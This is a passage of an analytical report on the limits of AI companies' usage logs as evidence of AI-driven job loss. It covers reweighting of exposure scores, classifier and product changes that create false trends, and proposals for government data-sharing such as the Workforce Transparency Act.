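If an occupation's score is doubled because it has twice its proper share of conversations, dividing the score by 2 corrects it. With this correction, the estimate for observed exposure shrank by 93 percent, from −0.139 to −0.010. The estimate for Copilot, whose mix of occupations is closer to the workforce's, shrank by 42 percent.

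Yin and Ogut also reweighted observed exposure and compared it with the government's ten-year job projections. Before reweighting, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.70 points less projected growth. Reweighting reduced that difference by 45 percent, to 0.38 points.

Dividing by the representation ratio, ψ, makes sense only if a score rises in proportion to an occupation's share of conversations, but published observed exposure doesn't rise with extra use of a task that has already passed its threshold. Suppose every programming task has passed the threshold and programming conversations then double. The published score for programmers stays the same while their representation ratio rises, so their reweighted score falls and they look less exposed because they used AI more.

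The rebuilt versions aren't close copies of the published measure either. The notes to one of Yin and Ogut's tables define the rebuilt score as the product of the theoretical score, the time spent on each task and that task's share of conversations within its occupation. This formula has no threshold and gives no extra weight to automated use. It also leaves out the occupation's overall share of conversations, which dividing by ψ is supposed to correct.

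The highest published score is 0.745, for computer programmers, while the highest score in the version with February 2026 usage is 1.07, which is impossible because a share of someone's work can't exceed 1. Scores that Yin and Ogut rebuilt from the two releases behind the published measure (August and November 2025) give estimates of −0.110 and −0.091, compared with −0.139 for the published measure. Three scores built in different ways from the February 2026 release give −0.155, −0.083 and −0.076. How a score is built can therefore change the estimate by a factor of about two, as much as the choice among the eight original scores.

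Reweighting also changes which occupations look most exposed. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are near the top of the original ranking. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers lead the reweighted one. These are large occupations, and their size is part of the reason they rise. For a score that is simply a share of conversations, dividing by ψ leaves nothing but the occupation's share of employment:

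share of conversations / (share of conversations / share of employment) = share of employment

Yin and Ogut's example of a $10 billion retraining fund has this problem. They calculate that distributing the money by Claude conversations instead of employment would direct $3.87 billion to well-paid occupations with many graduates. But distributing it by employment takes no account of AI. The example shows that Claude conversations are concentrated in better-paid work, not that the employment-based rule would direct money to the workers at greater risk.

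Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as bounds on the true effect, which implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduces employment by between 0.01 and 0.14 points. They assume that differences in how people use AI within occupations bias the estimate in the same direction as differences between occupations and don't reverse the order of the two estimates. They acknowledge that nobody can check these assumptions with current data.

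These bounds conflict with the paper's own model. If the model's assumptions hold, a rescaled score can only understate the true effect of one standard deviation of exposure, apart from sampling error. The true loss would then be at least 0.14 points, not between 0.01 and 0.14. If the assumptions fail, perhaps because the score also reflects the end of the pandemic, the true effect could lie above or below the bounds. The interval still shows how sensitive an estimate is to one particular adjustment.

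### Displaced workers leave the logs

Reweighting can't restore people who no longer appear in the data. Yin and Ogut point out that platform logs cover only the workers and tasks still visible on the platform. The logs are therefore better evidence of how remaining users work with AI than of whom AI has replaced.

Suppose 100 bookkeepers at a company use Claude equally often. Fifty hand over whole tasks, and the other 50 work through tasks with Claude. The company then lays off 40 of the first group and closes their accounts. If the others don't change their habits, total use falls by 40 percent, and the automated share of use falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent (10 of the remaining 60 people). An analyst who treated a rising automation share as a warning of job losses would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

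The company might also replace the bookkeepers' sessions with its own software. If that software used Claude, the requests would appear in API data, with no link to the people who used to do the work. If it used another company's model, the work would disappear from Anthropic's data. People the company would otherwise have hired would never appear in the data.

Even a visible fall in use wouldn't prove that jobs had disappeared, because workers may have moved to a different AI product. In a survey from late 2024, 73 percent of people who used AI at work used ChatGPT, 12 percent used Claude, and some used both.

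### Population surveys as a benchmark

Surveys of the whole workforce include people who don't use AI, who are missing from usage logs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of about 5,000 adults per round. They asked workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks, and asked which tasks they did and which they used AI for. They weighted the answers to match the Current Population Survey on demographics, employment and occupation.

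The survey's results differ greatly from the logs. Across 332 work activities, the survey's distribution of AI use correlates with the distribution in the logs at 0.34 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.10 for Microsoft. The logs also differ from each other, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38.

Bick and colleagues explain part of the problem with a simple equation for the number of chats about a task:

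chats = amount of work × share of workers using AI × chats per use

Suppose task A makes up 10 percent of all work and task B makes up 5 percent, and 40 percent of workers use AI for each. If task A takes 2 chats and task B takes 16, task B produces four times as many chats, so it looks much more exposed to AI in the logs, even though workers are equally likely to use AI for both tasks.

Reweighting also doesn't correct classification errors. About 15 percent of the OpenAI messages are classified as editing written material, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that together employ 2.4 percent of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a report or a legal document. A classifier without information about the user's job can easily put all of this editing into one general category and attribute it to the wrong occupations.

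Surveys can also separate some of the factors that ψ combines. Per job, computer occupations have about 12 times as many Claude.ai conversations as office and administrative occupations (9.5 / 0.8). But in a 2024 round of the survey, 47.9 percent of computer workers used AI at work, compared with 18.5 percent of office workers, a ratio of 2.6. The remaining factor of about 4.6 could reflect more chats per user, a preference for Claude, misclassified conversations or changes since 2024. Dividing by ψ removes the whole 12-fold difference, including the part that comes from real differences in adoption.

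A better correction would weight users instead of conversations:

weight = occupation's share of AI-using workers in the survey / its share of the platform's users

If managers were 10 percent of AI-using workers but 20 percent of a platform's users, each manager's conversations would get a weight of one half. Managers who used AI heavily would still count for more than those who used it rarely. To calculate these weights, the platform would need to know its users' occupations, for example from a sign-up form or a linked survey. It would also have to update the weights often, because more workers are using AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's summary of research by Bick and colleagues, reports that the share of workers using AI for their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026.

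The Census Bureau's business survey and its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey both ask about AI use and could provide further benchmarks. According to World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, about 30 percent of businesses with more than 250 employees report using AI. An AI company could compare the sizes and industries of its business customers with those of all firms that use AI, and weight its API data to match. These weights would suit API data better than weights based on workers, because the customer is a firm.

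The main limitation is sample size. Bick and colleagues had 13,920 employed respondents over four rounds, or an average of about 17 for each of roughly 800 occupations. If 40 percent of an occupation's workers use AI, the standard error with 17 respondents is about 12 percentage points. The sample is large enough to weight broad groups such as computer or office work, but too small to track young bookkeepers or junior programmers.

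The choice of benchmark can also reverse a finding. When Yin and Ogut replaced Claude-based observed exposure with survey-reported AI use, projected job growth was 1.67 points higher for each standard deviation increase in AI use. The estimate covers only 270 occupations, some with as few as five respondents, but it suggests that the link between Claude-based exposure and weak projected growth may not hold for AI use in general.

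## How product and classifier changes create false trends

An AI company's usage figures could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to jobs, even if its users perfectly represented the workforce. Anthropic and OpenAI add features, launch products and change how they sample and label conversations. Such changes have already moved some published figures by several percentage points within a few months.

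### Coding leaves the chat product

Suppose a chat service handles 100 chats, of which 30 are about coding, 10 about customer service and 60 about other things. Programmers then move 20 of the coding chats to a product that the data don't cover. Customer service's share of the remaining 80 chats rises from 10 percent to 12.5 percent, even though there are still only 10 customer service chats.

In general, if a fraction m of all chats leaves, the share of every category that keeps its chats grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − m). In the example, m is 0.2 and the factor is 1.25.

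Coding has been moving from Claude.ai to Anthropic's API, which also carries traffic from Claude Code. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the share of computer and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18 percent on Claude.ai since August 2025 and risen by 14 percent in the API. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives the August share on Claude.ai as 36.9 percent, so an 18 percent fall would leave it at about 30 percent.

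If coding chats left Claude.ai and nothing replaced them, about 9.5 of every 100 chats disappeared, and every other category's share grew by about 10 percent without any change in use. Management tasks grew from 3 to 5 percent of Claude.ai traffic, far more than this effect can explain. But a 10 percent rise in customer service's share over those six months would not be evidence of growing use.

Moving work between products can also change the automation share in both, even if nobody works differently. Suppose 50 of 100 Claude.ai conversations and 75 of 100 API records are automated. Twenty coding conversations, 12 of them automated, then move to the API. The automated share falls from 50 to 47.5 percent on Claude.ai (38 / 80) and from 75 to 72.5 percent on the API (87 / 120), while the combined total stays at 125 automated out of 200.

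Augmentation's share of use rose on both Claude.ai and the API in February 2026, which may have been a real change. Anthropic describes the coding that left Claude.ai as augmentation, so its departure should have lowered augmentation's share there. Separate figures for the two products can't establish whether the change was real.

Moving a task to the API can also raise an occupation's observed exposure, because Anthropic's score gives automated use more weight. Anthropic expects jobs whose tasks make this move to be closer to changing. That is plausible when a company builds Claude into its own software, but less so when a programmer switches to Claude Code for convenience. The Anthropic API sample for February includes both kinds of use.

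OpenAI's Signals series has a similar gap. Coding that moves from an individual ChatGPT account to Codex or a business account disappears from the series, so the shares of other topics rise.

### New features create new tasks

Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025 and a Research mode in April. By August, the share of conversations about searching databases and other sources had risen from 0.03 to 0.49 percent, and the share about internet and library research from 0.003 to 0.27 percent. Appel and colleagues link both increases to the new features.

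A 90-fold increase in library research could be mistaken for a sign of job losses among librarians or research assistants. People probably did use Claude for more research, since it had become more capable of doing it. But the timing of the increase reflects Anthropic's release schedule and doesn't show when, or whether, any employer changed its staffing.

New features can also make other uses seem to shrink. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8 percent of the total after OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. If people send more image requests and the same number of other requests, the shares of writing and programming fall.

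### New users and school holidays

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier ones, so the fall doesn't show that AI spread to new kinds of work. Anthropic attributes it partly to coding moving to the API and partly to a different mix of uses. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent.

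School holidays explain some of the drop in coursework. According to Anthropic, coursework's share of conversations fell by 5 points in countries where school was in session and by 12 points in countries where most students were on break. The overall fall was 7 points, so the countries on break must have had roughly two-sevenths of the conversations. If the break caused the extra 7-point fall in those countries, it lowered the overall share by about 2 points, and something else lowered it by the other 5.

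Most of the conversations counted toward education occupations are help with coursework, so a school holiday can look like a fall in AI use for teachers' work.

New users also changed the mix. Sign-ups increased from around February, and the sampling week of 5 to 12 February overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. Among the newest users, 44 percent of conversations were personal, compared with 38 percent among people who had joined a year earlier. Even replacing every year-old account with a new one would raise personal use by only 6 points, so new users can't explain the whole 7-point increase. The loss of coursework chats alone would have raised the personal share from 35 to about 38 percent.

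The average hourly wage attached to Claude.ai tasks also fell, from $49.30 to $47.90. Anthropic attributes most of the fall to an increase in simple questions about things like sports results and the weather, and to a decrease in coding. The method matches even these simple questions to an occupational task and gives them the wage of the people who do that task for a living, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that AI is spreading to lower-paid jobs.

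### Changes in sampling

In June 2026, Anthropic switched from seven-day samples to continuous sampling, so a holiday or an advertising campaign can no longer dominate an entire release. But the switch also makes the new figures harder to compare with the old ones. Anthropic introduced it together with a new category that combines chat with Cowork, and that category isn't the same as Claude.ai in earlier releases.

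Monthly figures can also change because some months have more weekend days than others, a problem that a seven-day sample avoids. Personal use makes up about 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. April 2026 had 8 weekend days and May had 10. If every day had the same number of conversations, personal use would rise from 39.0 percent in April to 39.8 percent in May without any change in behavior.

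A larger sample can create a false trend by including rarer tasks. Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, counting only tasks that appeared at least 15 times. In a sample of a million, the same minimum includes tasks that are ten times rarer, and the estimate rises to about 5 points, which a reader could mistake for a near tripling of AI's potential. Anthropic raised the minimum to 200 to adjust for the larger sample, which brought the estimate back to 1.8 points.

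Cumulative measures can also create false trends. By November 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs, up from about 36 percent in the first edition of the Index. The later figure combines all the samples up to that date, so it can rise as Anthropic collects more samples but can't fall if people stop using Claude for a task.

### Changes in classification

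From time to time, the companies replace the AI models that label the conversations. If p is the true share of automated conversations, the measured share is

s·p + f·(1 − p)

where s is the fraction of automated conversations that the classifier recognizes and f is the fraction of other conversations that it wrongly labels as automated. Suppose p is 45 percent and f is 10 percent. If a new classifier raises s from 80 to 90 percent, the measured share rises from 41.5 to 46 percent, although people use AI exactly as before.

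Classifier changes can especially distort trends in rare tasks. If a task makes up 0.5 percent of conversations, a classifier might detect 90 percent of them and also mislabel 0.1 percent of other conversations as that task. If the mislabeling rate rises to 0.2 percent, the task's measured share increases by about 18 percent, even though its actual share hasn't changed. Many of the tasks that distinguish one occupation from another are this rare.

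Appel and colleagues measured the effect of switching Anthropic's classifier from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. The new model labeled 49 percent of the August 2025 conversations as automation, while the old one labeled 45 percent of the same conversations as automation. Anthropic had reported 41 percent for January. The increase since January was therefore 8 points with the new classifier but only 4 with the old one, assuming the January labels are comparable with Sonnet 3.7's.

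For November 2025, Anthropic switched its classifier to Sonnet 4.5 and reported that automation had fallen by 4 points, to 45 percent. The drop is as large as the gap between the two classifiers in August. Anthropic calls the effects of such switches modest and suggests that new features, including file creation and memory, may have encouraged more collaborative use. It also notes that the shift occurred across many kinds of work, which makes a change in the mix of tasks a less likely cause, but a new classifier could also change labels that broadly.

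Classifiers also have to choose between nearly identical tasks. O\*NET has two versions of the task of modifying software to correct errors. In the data from Appel and colleagues, one rose from 2.5 to 3.8 percent of conversations and the other fell from 4.8 to 2.7 percent. Together they fell only from 7.3 to 6.5 percent. An analyst who assigned each version to a different occupation would see a 52 percent rise in one occupation and a 44 percent fall in the other.

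Even the occupational codes can change. Anthropic used the 2019 version of the codes for its February 2026 figures, but the 2010 version in earlier reports. The reported share of Claude.ai conversations involving computer and mathematical tasks rose from 34 percent in November 2025 to 35 percent in February 2026. Coding was leaving the product during that time, so the new codes probably hid a fall. Changes like these may also partly explain why measures from different releases can give different results when researchers compare them with the same jobs data.

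### Prices, limits, outages and rival services

There is much less evidence about the effects of prices and service problems. Appel and colleagues found weak price sensitivity among API customers, whose most common tasks tended to cost more than rarer ones. This comparison between tasks doesn't show how much usage would shift if Anthropic changed its prices.

Usage limits may affect which model people choose. Paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, then the most capable model class, for 55 percent of computer tasks and 45 percent of educational ones. Anthropic suggests that some people save Opus for harder tasks to avoid reaching their limits. A stricter limit could also lead people to combine several questions in one chat or take some to another service. Either change would reduce the number of chats without reducing the amount of work done with AI.

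Neither Anthropic's March report nor OpenAI's data dictionary marks outages or tracks people who switch to another provider. An outage lasting a whole weekday would remove about a seventh of a week's conversations but hardly change the usage shares. Based on the weekday and weekend figures above, personal use would rise only from 39.3 to 40.0 percent.

Switching between providers can have a larger and more lasting effect. If a company with many bookkeepers moves from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic's data show a fall in bookkeeping, but OpenAI's Signals data may show no change because they exclude business accounts.

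### One agent session can replace dozens of exchanges

An agent can write code, test it and correct its own mistakes after a single request. The same work might take dozens of exchanges in a chat. As a result, counts of chats, users, tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and completed tasks can move in different directions.

Suppose ten programmers fix 100 bugs in a month by chatting with an AI model. The next month, eight of them use an agent that fixes three bugs per session, and the other two no longer appear in the data.

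| Measure | Month with chats | Month with agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Chats or sessions | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| Requests typed by people | 1,000 | 40 | −96% |
| Calls to the model | 1,000 | 2,000 | +100% |
| Tokens | 2 million | 8 million | +300% |
| Bugs fixed | 100 | 120 | +20% |

An analyst who counted sessions would conclude that AI use had collapsed, while one who counted tokens would conclude that it had grown sharply. Neither count shows whether the two programmers missing from the data lost their jobs or switched to another product.

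Anthropic's studies use different units. Its study of Claude Code counts sessions, about 400,000 from about 235,000 people. In the Economic Index's API data, each record is one request and its response, sometimes from the middle of a session, and is not linked to other records. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks, so one session can appear in the Index as many pieces of work. An increase in API records may therefore partly reflect agents splitting their work more finely.

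Tokens measure computing effort better than they measure work. Anthropic found that, compared with the median conversation, conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one-twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. If developers made a model more efficient, its token count could fall even though it did the same work.

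Completed tasks would be the most useful unit, but they are hard to identify. In November 2025, Claude judged 67 percent of Claude.ai conversations successful, compared with 49 percent of API records. Anthropic suggests the gap may partly reflect the chance to clarify and correct things over several turns in a chat. If a fifth of Claude.ai's work moved to the API and took on the API's success rate, the measured rate across all the work originally on Claude.ai would fall from 67 to 63.4 percent, even if people got equally good results.

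Since June 2026, Anthropic has also classified what each conversation produces, such as a document, an explanation or an app. This makes it easier to compare a long chat with a single agent session that produces the same kind of output. But a document can be anything from a paragraph to a 50-page report. Earlier editions also don't include these figures, so there is no earlier data to compare them with.

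### Keeping the figures comparable

Anthropic and OpenAI already use some methods that make their figures easier to compare over time.

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed classifier | Ran an older model on the August 2025 data | Reused its 2025 instructions for classifying messages | May misjudge new kinds of use |
| Overlap or adjust samples | Adjusted the minimum task count for a larger sample | Weights each day to match actual traffic | Doesn't correct for new products or users |
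| Follow the same users | Compares newer and older accounts at one time | Follows a sample of new accounts | People leave, and their habits change |
| Publish levels | Mostly shares | Shares and rankings | Growth in users raises the level |
| Record product changes | Mentions some in its reports | Mentions some in its articles | Doesn't show the size of the effect |
| Pool providers | No | No | Companies count different things |

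A test that runs both classifiers on the same data lets researchers join an old series to a new one. Sonnet 4's automation figure was 4 points higher than Sonnet 3.7's in August 2025, so they could subtract 4 points from later Sonnet 4 figures. But the difference could change as people's use changes, and it could be much larger for a single occupation. Each new classifier would also require another correction with its own error. Four independent corrections, each with a typical error of 1 point, would have a combined error of about 2 points.

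Reclassifying all the old conversations with one model would avoid this chain of corrections, but privacy rules may require the company to delete those conversations. Keeping the instructions constant, as OpenAI did for the first version of Signals, helps only partly, because a different model may classify the same conversation differently under the same instructions.

OpenAI's daily weights address a narrower problem, changes in how OpenAI records messages. If 4 percent of a month's messages came from one day but only 3 percent of the sample did, each sampled message from that day would get a weight of 4/3. OpenAI says the weights never exceed 1.5. Anthropic could link its continuous data to its older releases by processing a seven-day window of that data with the old method.

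*A constant panel* follows the same users over time, so new sign-ups can't change the mix of users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* tracks a 0.1 percent sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. After six months, users sent 50 percent more messages a day than when they joined and had tried twice as many kinds of tasks. Use can therefore rise in a constant panel because people get used to the product. The observations ended on 31 May, so only accounts created by the end of November could be followed for a full six months.

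A panel would also have to keep people in its data after they stop using the service. Anthropic notes that its comparison of newer and older users leaves out everyone who signed up a year earlier and then left. Some of them may have lost their jobs. Following each person across chat, Cowork and Claude Code would avoid counting people who switch products as having left.

Publishing the number of chats in each category would immediately show that the change in share is an artifact. In the first example, the counts would show customer service staying at 10 chats while coding fell from 30 to 10. Researchers who have only shares can check the ratio between two categories that they know haven't moved. In the example, there was one customer service chat for every six in the "other" category, both before and after the coding chats left.

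Dated records of product changes would help researchers separate the effects of a new feature from those of a change in the economy, but a worldwide launch leaves no unaffected group for comparison. AI companies could create such a group by introducing some features gradually, as Craigslist did with its fees, and publishing the schedule.

Records of changes to the dataset also matter. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives its data a version number, so researchers can cite the version they used. A fair test would also require the older files, as Google's revised flu estimates showed.

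Pooling data from several providers would cancel out most switching between them, but only if the companies measured usage in the same unit. If 200 bookkeeping conversations with five user messages each moved from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic would count 200 fewer conversations and OpenAI 1,000 more messages. Adding the two changes would give an increase of 800, even though people did the same amount of bookkeeping with AI.

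## Who would supply the data, and on what terms

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which usage figures to publish, when to publish them and how to define them, and either could stop publishing altogether. The US government has started asking AI companies for data, but so far it has left most of these decisions to them.

### What an AI company gains and loses

An AI company has reasons both to exaggerate its effect on jobs and to play it down. Customers and investors will pay more for a product that does a lot of paid work, so the company gains from figures that show heavy use and growing automation. But evidence that the product removes jobs could lead to regulation or turn the public against the company. The direction of the bias could change when a company stops looking for investors and starts opposing a bill, so analysts can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

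These incentives can affect the results without anyone falsifying a number. The occupation in the earlier example of observed exposure scored 0.55 because Massenkoff and McCrory gave augmentation half the weight of automation. It would have scored 0.40 if they had given augmentation no weight and 0.70 if they had given it full weight. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the weight for commercial reasons, but a company that wanted a higher or lower figure could get one through a defensible choice.

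The best-documented dispute over a company's economic research concerns OpenAI. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cites four unnamed people who said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible economic harms. They said this contributed to at least two members of its economic research team leaving. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and being a "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

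OpenAI has since launched Signals and published its study of how often people use ChatGPT for other occupations' work, so it still publishes economic research. But regular figures on use don't show whether a company is holding back findings about job losses. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is doing so either. It has published a study showing that juniors make up a shrinking share of its technical staff, but that study also advertises how much work Claude can do, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would publish a result that could only hurt it.

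### What BLS uses now

BLS already relies on data that AI companies chose to publish. In August 2026 it sorted 831 occupations into four categories of AI exposure, from low to very high. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* lists five inputs, all free to the public when BLS compiled them.

Three of the inputs are theoretical: the task scores from Eloundou and co-authors, similar ratings that Eisfeldt and colleagues generated with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a survey by Felten, Raj and Seamans on whether particular AI applications were related to the abilities a job requires. Anthropic's observed exposure scores and the Microsoft team's study of Copilot, the other two, are based on actual use.

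For each input, BLS ranked the occupations from least to most exposed. It then calculated each occupation's median rank on the three theoretical inputs and its median rank on the two usage inputs, and used a clustering algorithm to form the categories. The median of two numbers is their average, so an occupation at the 90th percentile for Claude use and the 50th for Copilot use gets a combined rank at the 70th. This hides a large disagreement, which could come from different definitions. For example, Anthropic's score gives more weight to automated use, while Microsoft's takes into account how often the AI succeeded.

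These categories can't provide early warning of job losses, because ranks don't show whether AI use is rising overall. BLS cautions that a category is not a forecast of employment. TechInformed reports that the 206 occupations in the top category include customer service representatives, whose employment BLS expects to fall 5 percent by 2035, and web developers, whose employment it expects to grow nearly 4 percent.

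Because BLS used only published results, it couldn't check how the companies classified the underlying conversations. It would also have no newer Claude data if Anthropic stopped publishing.

### The Labor Department's agreements

In August 2026 Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, told Axios that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. The data are supposed to show how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go, and Sonderling promised to make the findings public.

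All four companies are also among the 41 founding partners of the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub*, a research project that will combine public and private data. In April, before the hub launched, the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said private companies had data with "leading indicators" of economic change. Many of those companies had never shared data in this way, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

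The terms remain undisclosed. Neither Sonderling's remarks nor the hub's web page explains:

- which data each company will supply, and for what period
- how often the companies will update the data
- whether the department will receive individual records or only summaries
- whether a company can withdraw, or review findings before publication

The first two points determine whether the data could reveal job losses before official figures do. The phrase "where they expect adoption to go" also suggests that some of the data may be companies' forecasts rather than records of use.

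The hub's partners include several companies with direct information about jobs, such as Indeed, LinkedIn and the workforce software companies UKG and Workday. If the department could link their records to AI use at the same employers, it could check whether heavy use came before cuts in hiring, but it has not announced any plan to do so. The partners do not include Anthropic, which publishes the most detailed usage data by occupation, or ADP, whose payroll records show the clearest decline in employment among young workers.

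The department isn't a neutral judge of the results either. Axios reports that Sonderling shares the Trump administration's doubts that AI will cause widespread job losses. In August 2025, Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after accusing her without evidence of rigging jobs data. Fixing the publication schedule and definitions in advance would make it harder for the companies or the government to hold back an unwelcome figure.

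### ADP's break with the Federal Reserve

A company that shares data voluntarily can stop at any time. For years, ADP gave the Federal Reserve its payroll data. *Alternative Data and Monetary Policy* (Sahm, 2025) describes their value at the start of the pandemic, when the Fed's internal estimates based on them showed large job losses in late March 2020, more than a month before the BLS jobs report did.

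ADP stopped supplying the data to the Fed after Fed governor Christopher Waller referred to them in a speech on 28 August 2025. Bloomberg's *Fed's Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025) reported this in October, during the government shutdown. Nobody has publicly established why ADP ended the arrangement.

Financial Planning's *ADP rolls out weekly US payrolls after halting data to Fed* reports that ADP soon began publishing weekly estimates, but as four-week averages. Suppose private employers had been adding 10,000 jobs a week and then began losing 30,000 a week. The first average to include a bad week would be zero, and the full loss would take four weeks to appear. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) notes that the Fed had also received more detail than ADP's public monthly report contained. An AI company that ended a private agreement could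 likewise keep publishing figures that were much less useful for detecting a sudden change.

### The Federal Reserve's task forces

The Fed is looking for new data again. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, has set up five task forces of outside experts, including one on data sources. The Federal Reserve's *Data Sources* (2026) lists the leaders of that task force as the economists Raj Chetty and Kevin Murphy and the former Walmart chief executive Doug McMillon. Chetty is known for using private data to track the economy in real time.

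Warsh hoped to receive recommendations by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026), though the most important ones would probably need approval from other Fed policymakers. The data task force had apparently not published any by early December. It could recommend buying data, negotiating access or improving official surveys, but only some of these would make the Fed less dependent on companies' goodwill.

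A separate task force is studying AI's effects on productivity and jobs, and two of its three leaders have ties to companies that publish or study usage data. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive, and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. The third leader is the technology investor Marc Andreessen. In August, *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026), from Senator Warnock's office, asked Warsh to include people who represent workers.

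### The Workforce Transparency Act

The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, which Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced on 30 April 2026, would give companies a standard way to share usage data with the government. AI companies and their business customers could submit summaries to the Labor Department, and BLS would run the program with the Census Bureau. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

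Participation would be voluntary, and federal agencies could not draw negative conclusions about a company that declined. The summaries would show how AI use is divided among broad categories, such as writing, coding and translation. Companies could break these figures down by state or metropolitan area and by age range, and report changes over time. The Labor Department would define the categories after public consultation.

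The bill does not ask for figures by occupation, for counts of use or for the automated share.

#### The 91-day limit

The bill would also bar the department from accepting information less than 91 days old, so a company could not submit data for 15 June until 14 September, or for the whole of June until 29 September. By 14 September, BLS would normally have published its jobs reports for June, July and August.

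Data this old could not be used to nowcast the monthly unemployment rate. AI use would have to lead unemployment by at least two months just for the usage data to arrive at the same time as the official figure. For example, if AI use changed in mid-June and unemployment in mid-August, the June usage data and the August jobs report would both come out in September.

The limit matters less for detailed statistics, because complete second-quarter data could arrive about two months before the quarterly count from tax records and many months before official employment figures by occupation. But the bill sets no deadline for adding submissions to its public database and requires a report to Congress only once a year.

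Companies already publish faster than this. OpenAI's October update included September figures less than four weeks old. The bill would not stop a company from publishing such figures itself, so the public could have them about two months before the company was allowed to submit them under the program.

The bill gives no reason for the 91 days. That is 13 weeks, or one quarter, so the limit may be meant to keep the data from revealing a company's sales before it reports its quarterly results. If so, a shorter delay for shares of use and a longer one for total volume might protect the company just as well.

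Under one provision, a company's first submission could cover the previous two years. That would give researchers about 21 months of history, since the latest 91 days would be left out.

#### Privacy rules and their side effects

The bill would bar companies from submitting personal data, trade secrets, or information that their contracts or policies commit them to protect. Submissions would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. The department could publish only combined figures that did not attribute data to any participating company.

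These rules protect users and businesses, but they would make the combined series hard to interpret. Suppose two companies report the same number of interactions. Coding makes up 40 percent of use at one and 10 percent at the other, so the combined share is 25 percent. If the company with more coding stops participating, the published share drops to 10 percent even though nobody has changed how they use AI. Outsiders might not know that the company has left.

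If only two companies took part, either could subtract its own data from the total and work out the other's, so the department might have to withhold the figures entirely.

The exception for confidential contracts could also leave out much of the business use most likely to affect staffing. The department could go to court over a deliberate misrepresentation, but the bill gives it no power to inspect logs, which it would usually need to discover one.

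The most useful provision may be the one that would require BLS to set up a working group to develop public labor data that combine age and occupation. Such data could directly show a fall in employment among young programmers. The provision doesn't involve AI companies, and the 91-day limit would not apply to the data.

### Asking employers and workers instead

Two other Senate proposals, the AI DATA Act (S. 4742) and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would collect information from workers or employers instead of AI companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Warner introduced the Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs they made and positions they left empty because of AI.

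Employers know about canceled vacancies, which don't appear in usage logs or unemployment claims. But they would have to judge whether AI was the reason, and their own interests could bias what they report. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or leave AI out to avoid bad publicity. Reports of layoffs would also describe jobs already lost, so they could make official figures more informative but wouldn't give advance warning.

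Household surveys also reach people who no longer appear in AI usage logs, but someone whose job application was rejected rarely knows whether AI was the reason. New questions would also have to go into surveys that are already losing respondents.

Congress has also shown interest in this approach. A directive attached to the 2026 federal budget called on BLS to track job loss, creation and displacement due to AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). Nine senators from both parties followed up in the spring with a letter requesting better data collection.

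### Voluntary summaries or access for statistical agencies

Privacy is the strongest argument for letting companies submit only summaries. People tell chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and their employers' confidential plans, and the government can't leak or misuse conversations it never receives. Detailed usage figures could also reveal where a company is winning customers. A voluntary program might start sooner, because companies would have less reason to fight it in court or keep fewer records. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* recommends agreements with leading developers, along with standards for sharing anonymized usage statistics.

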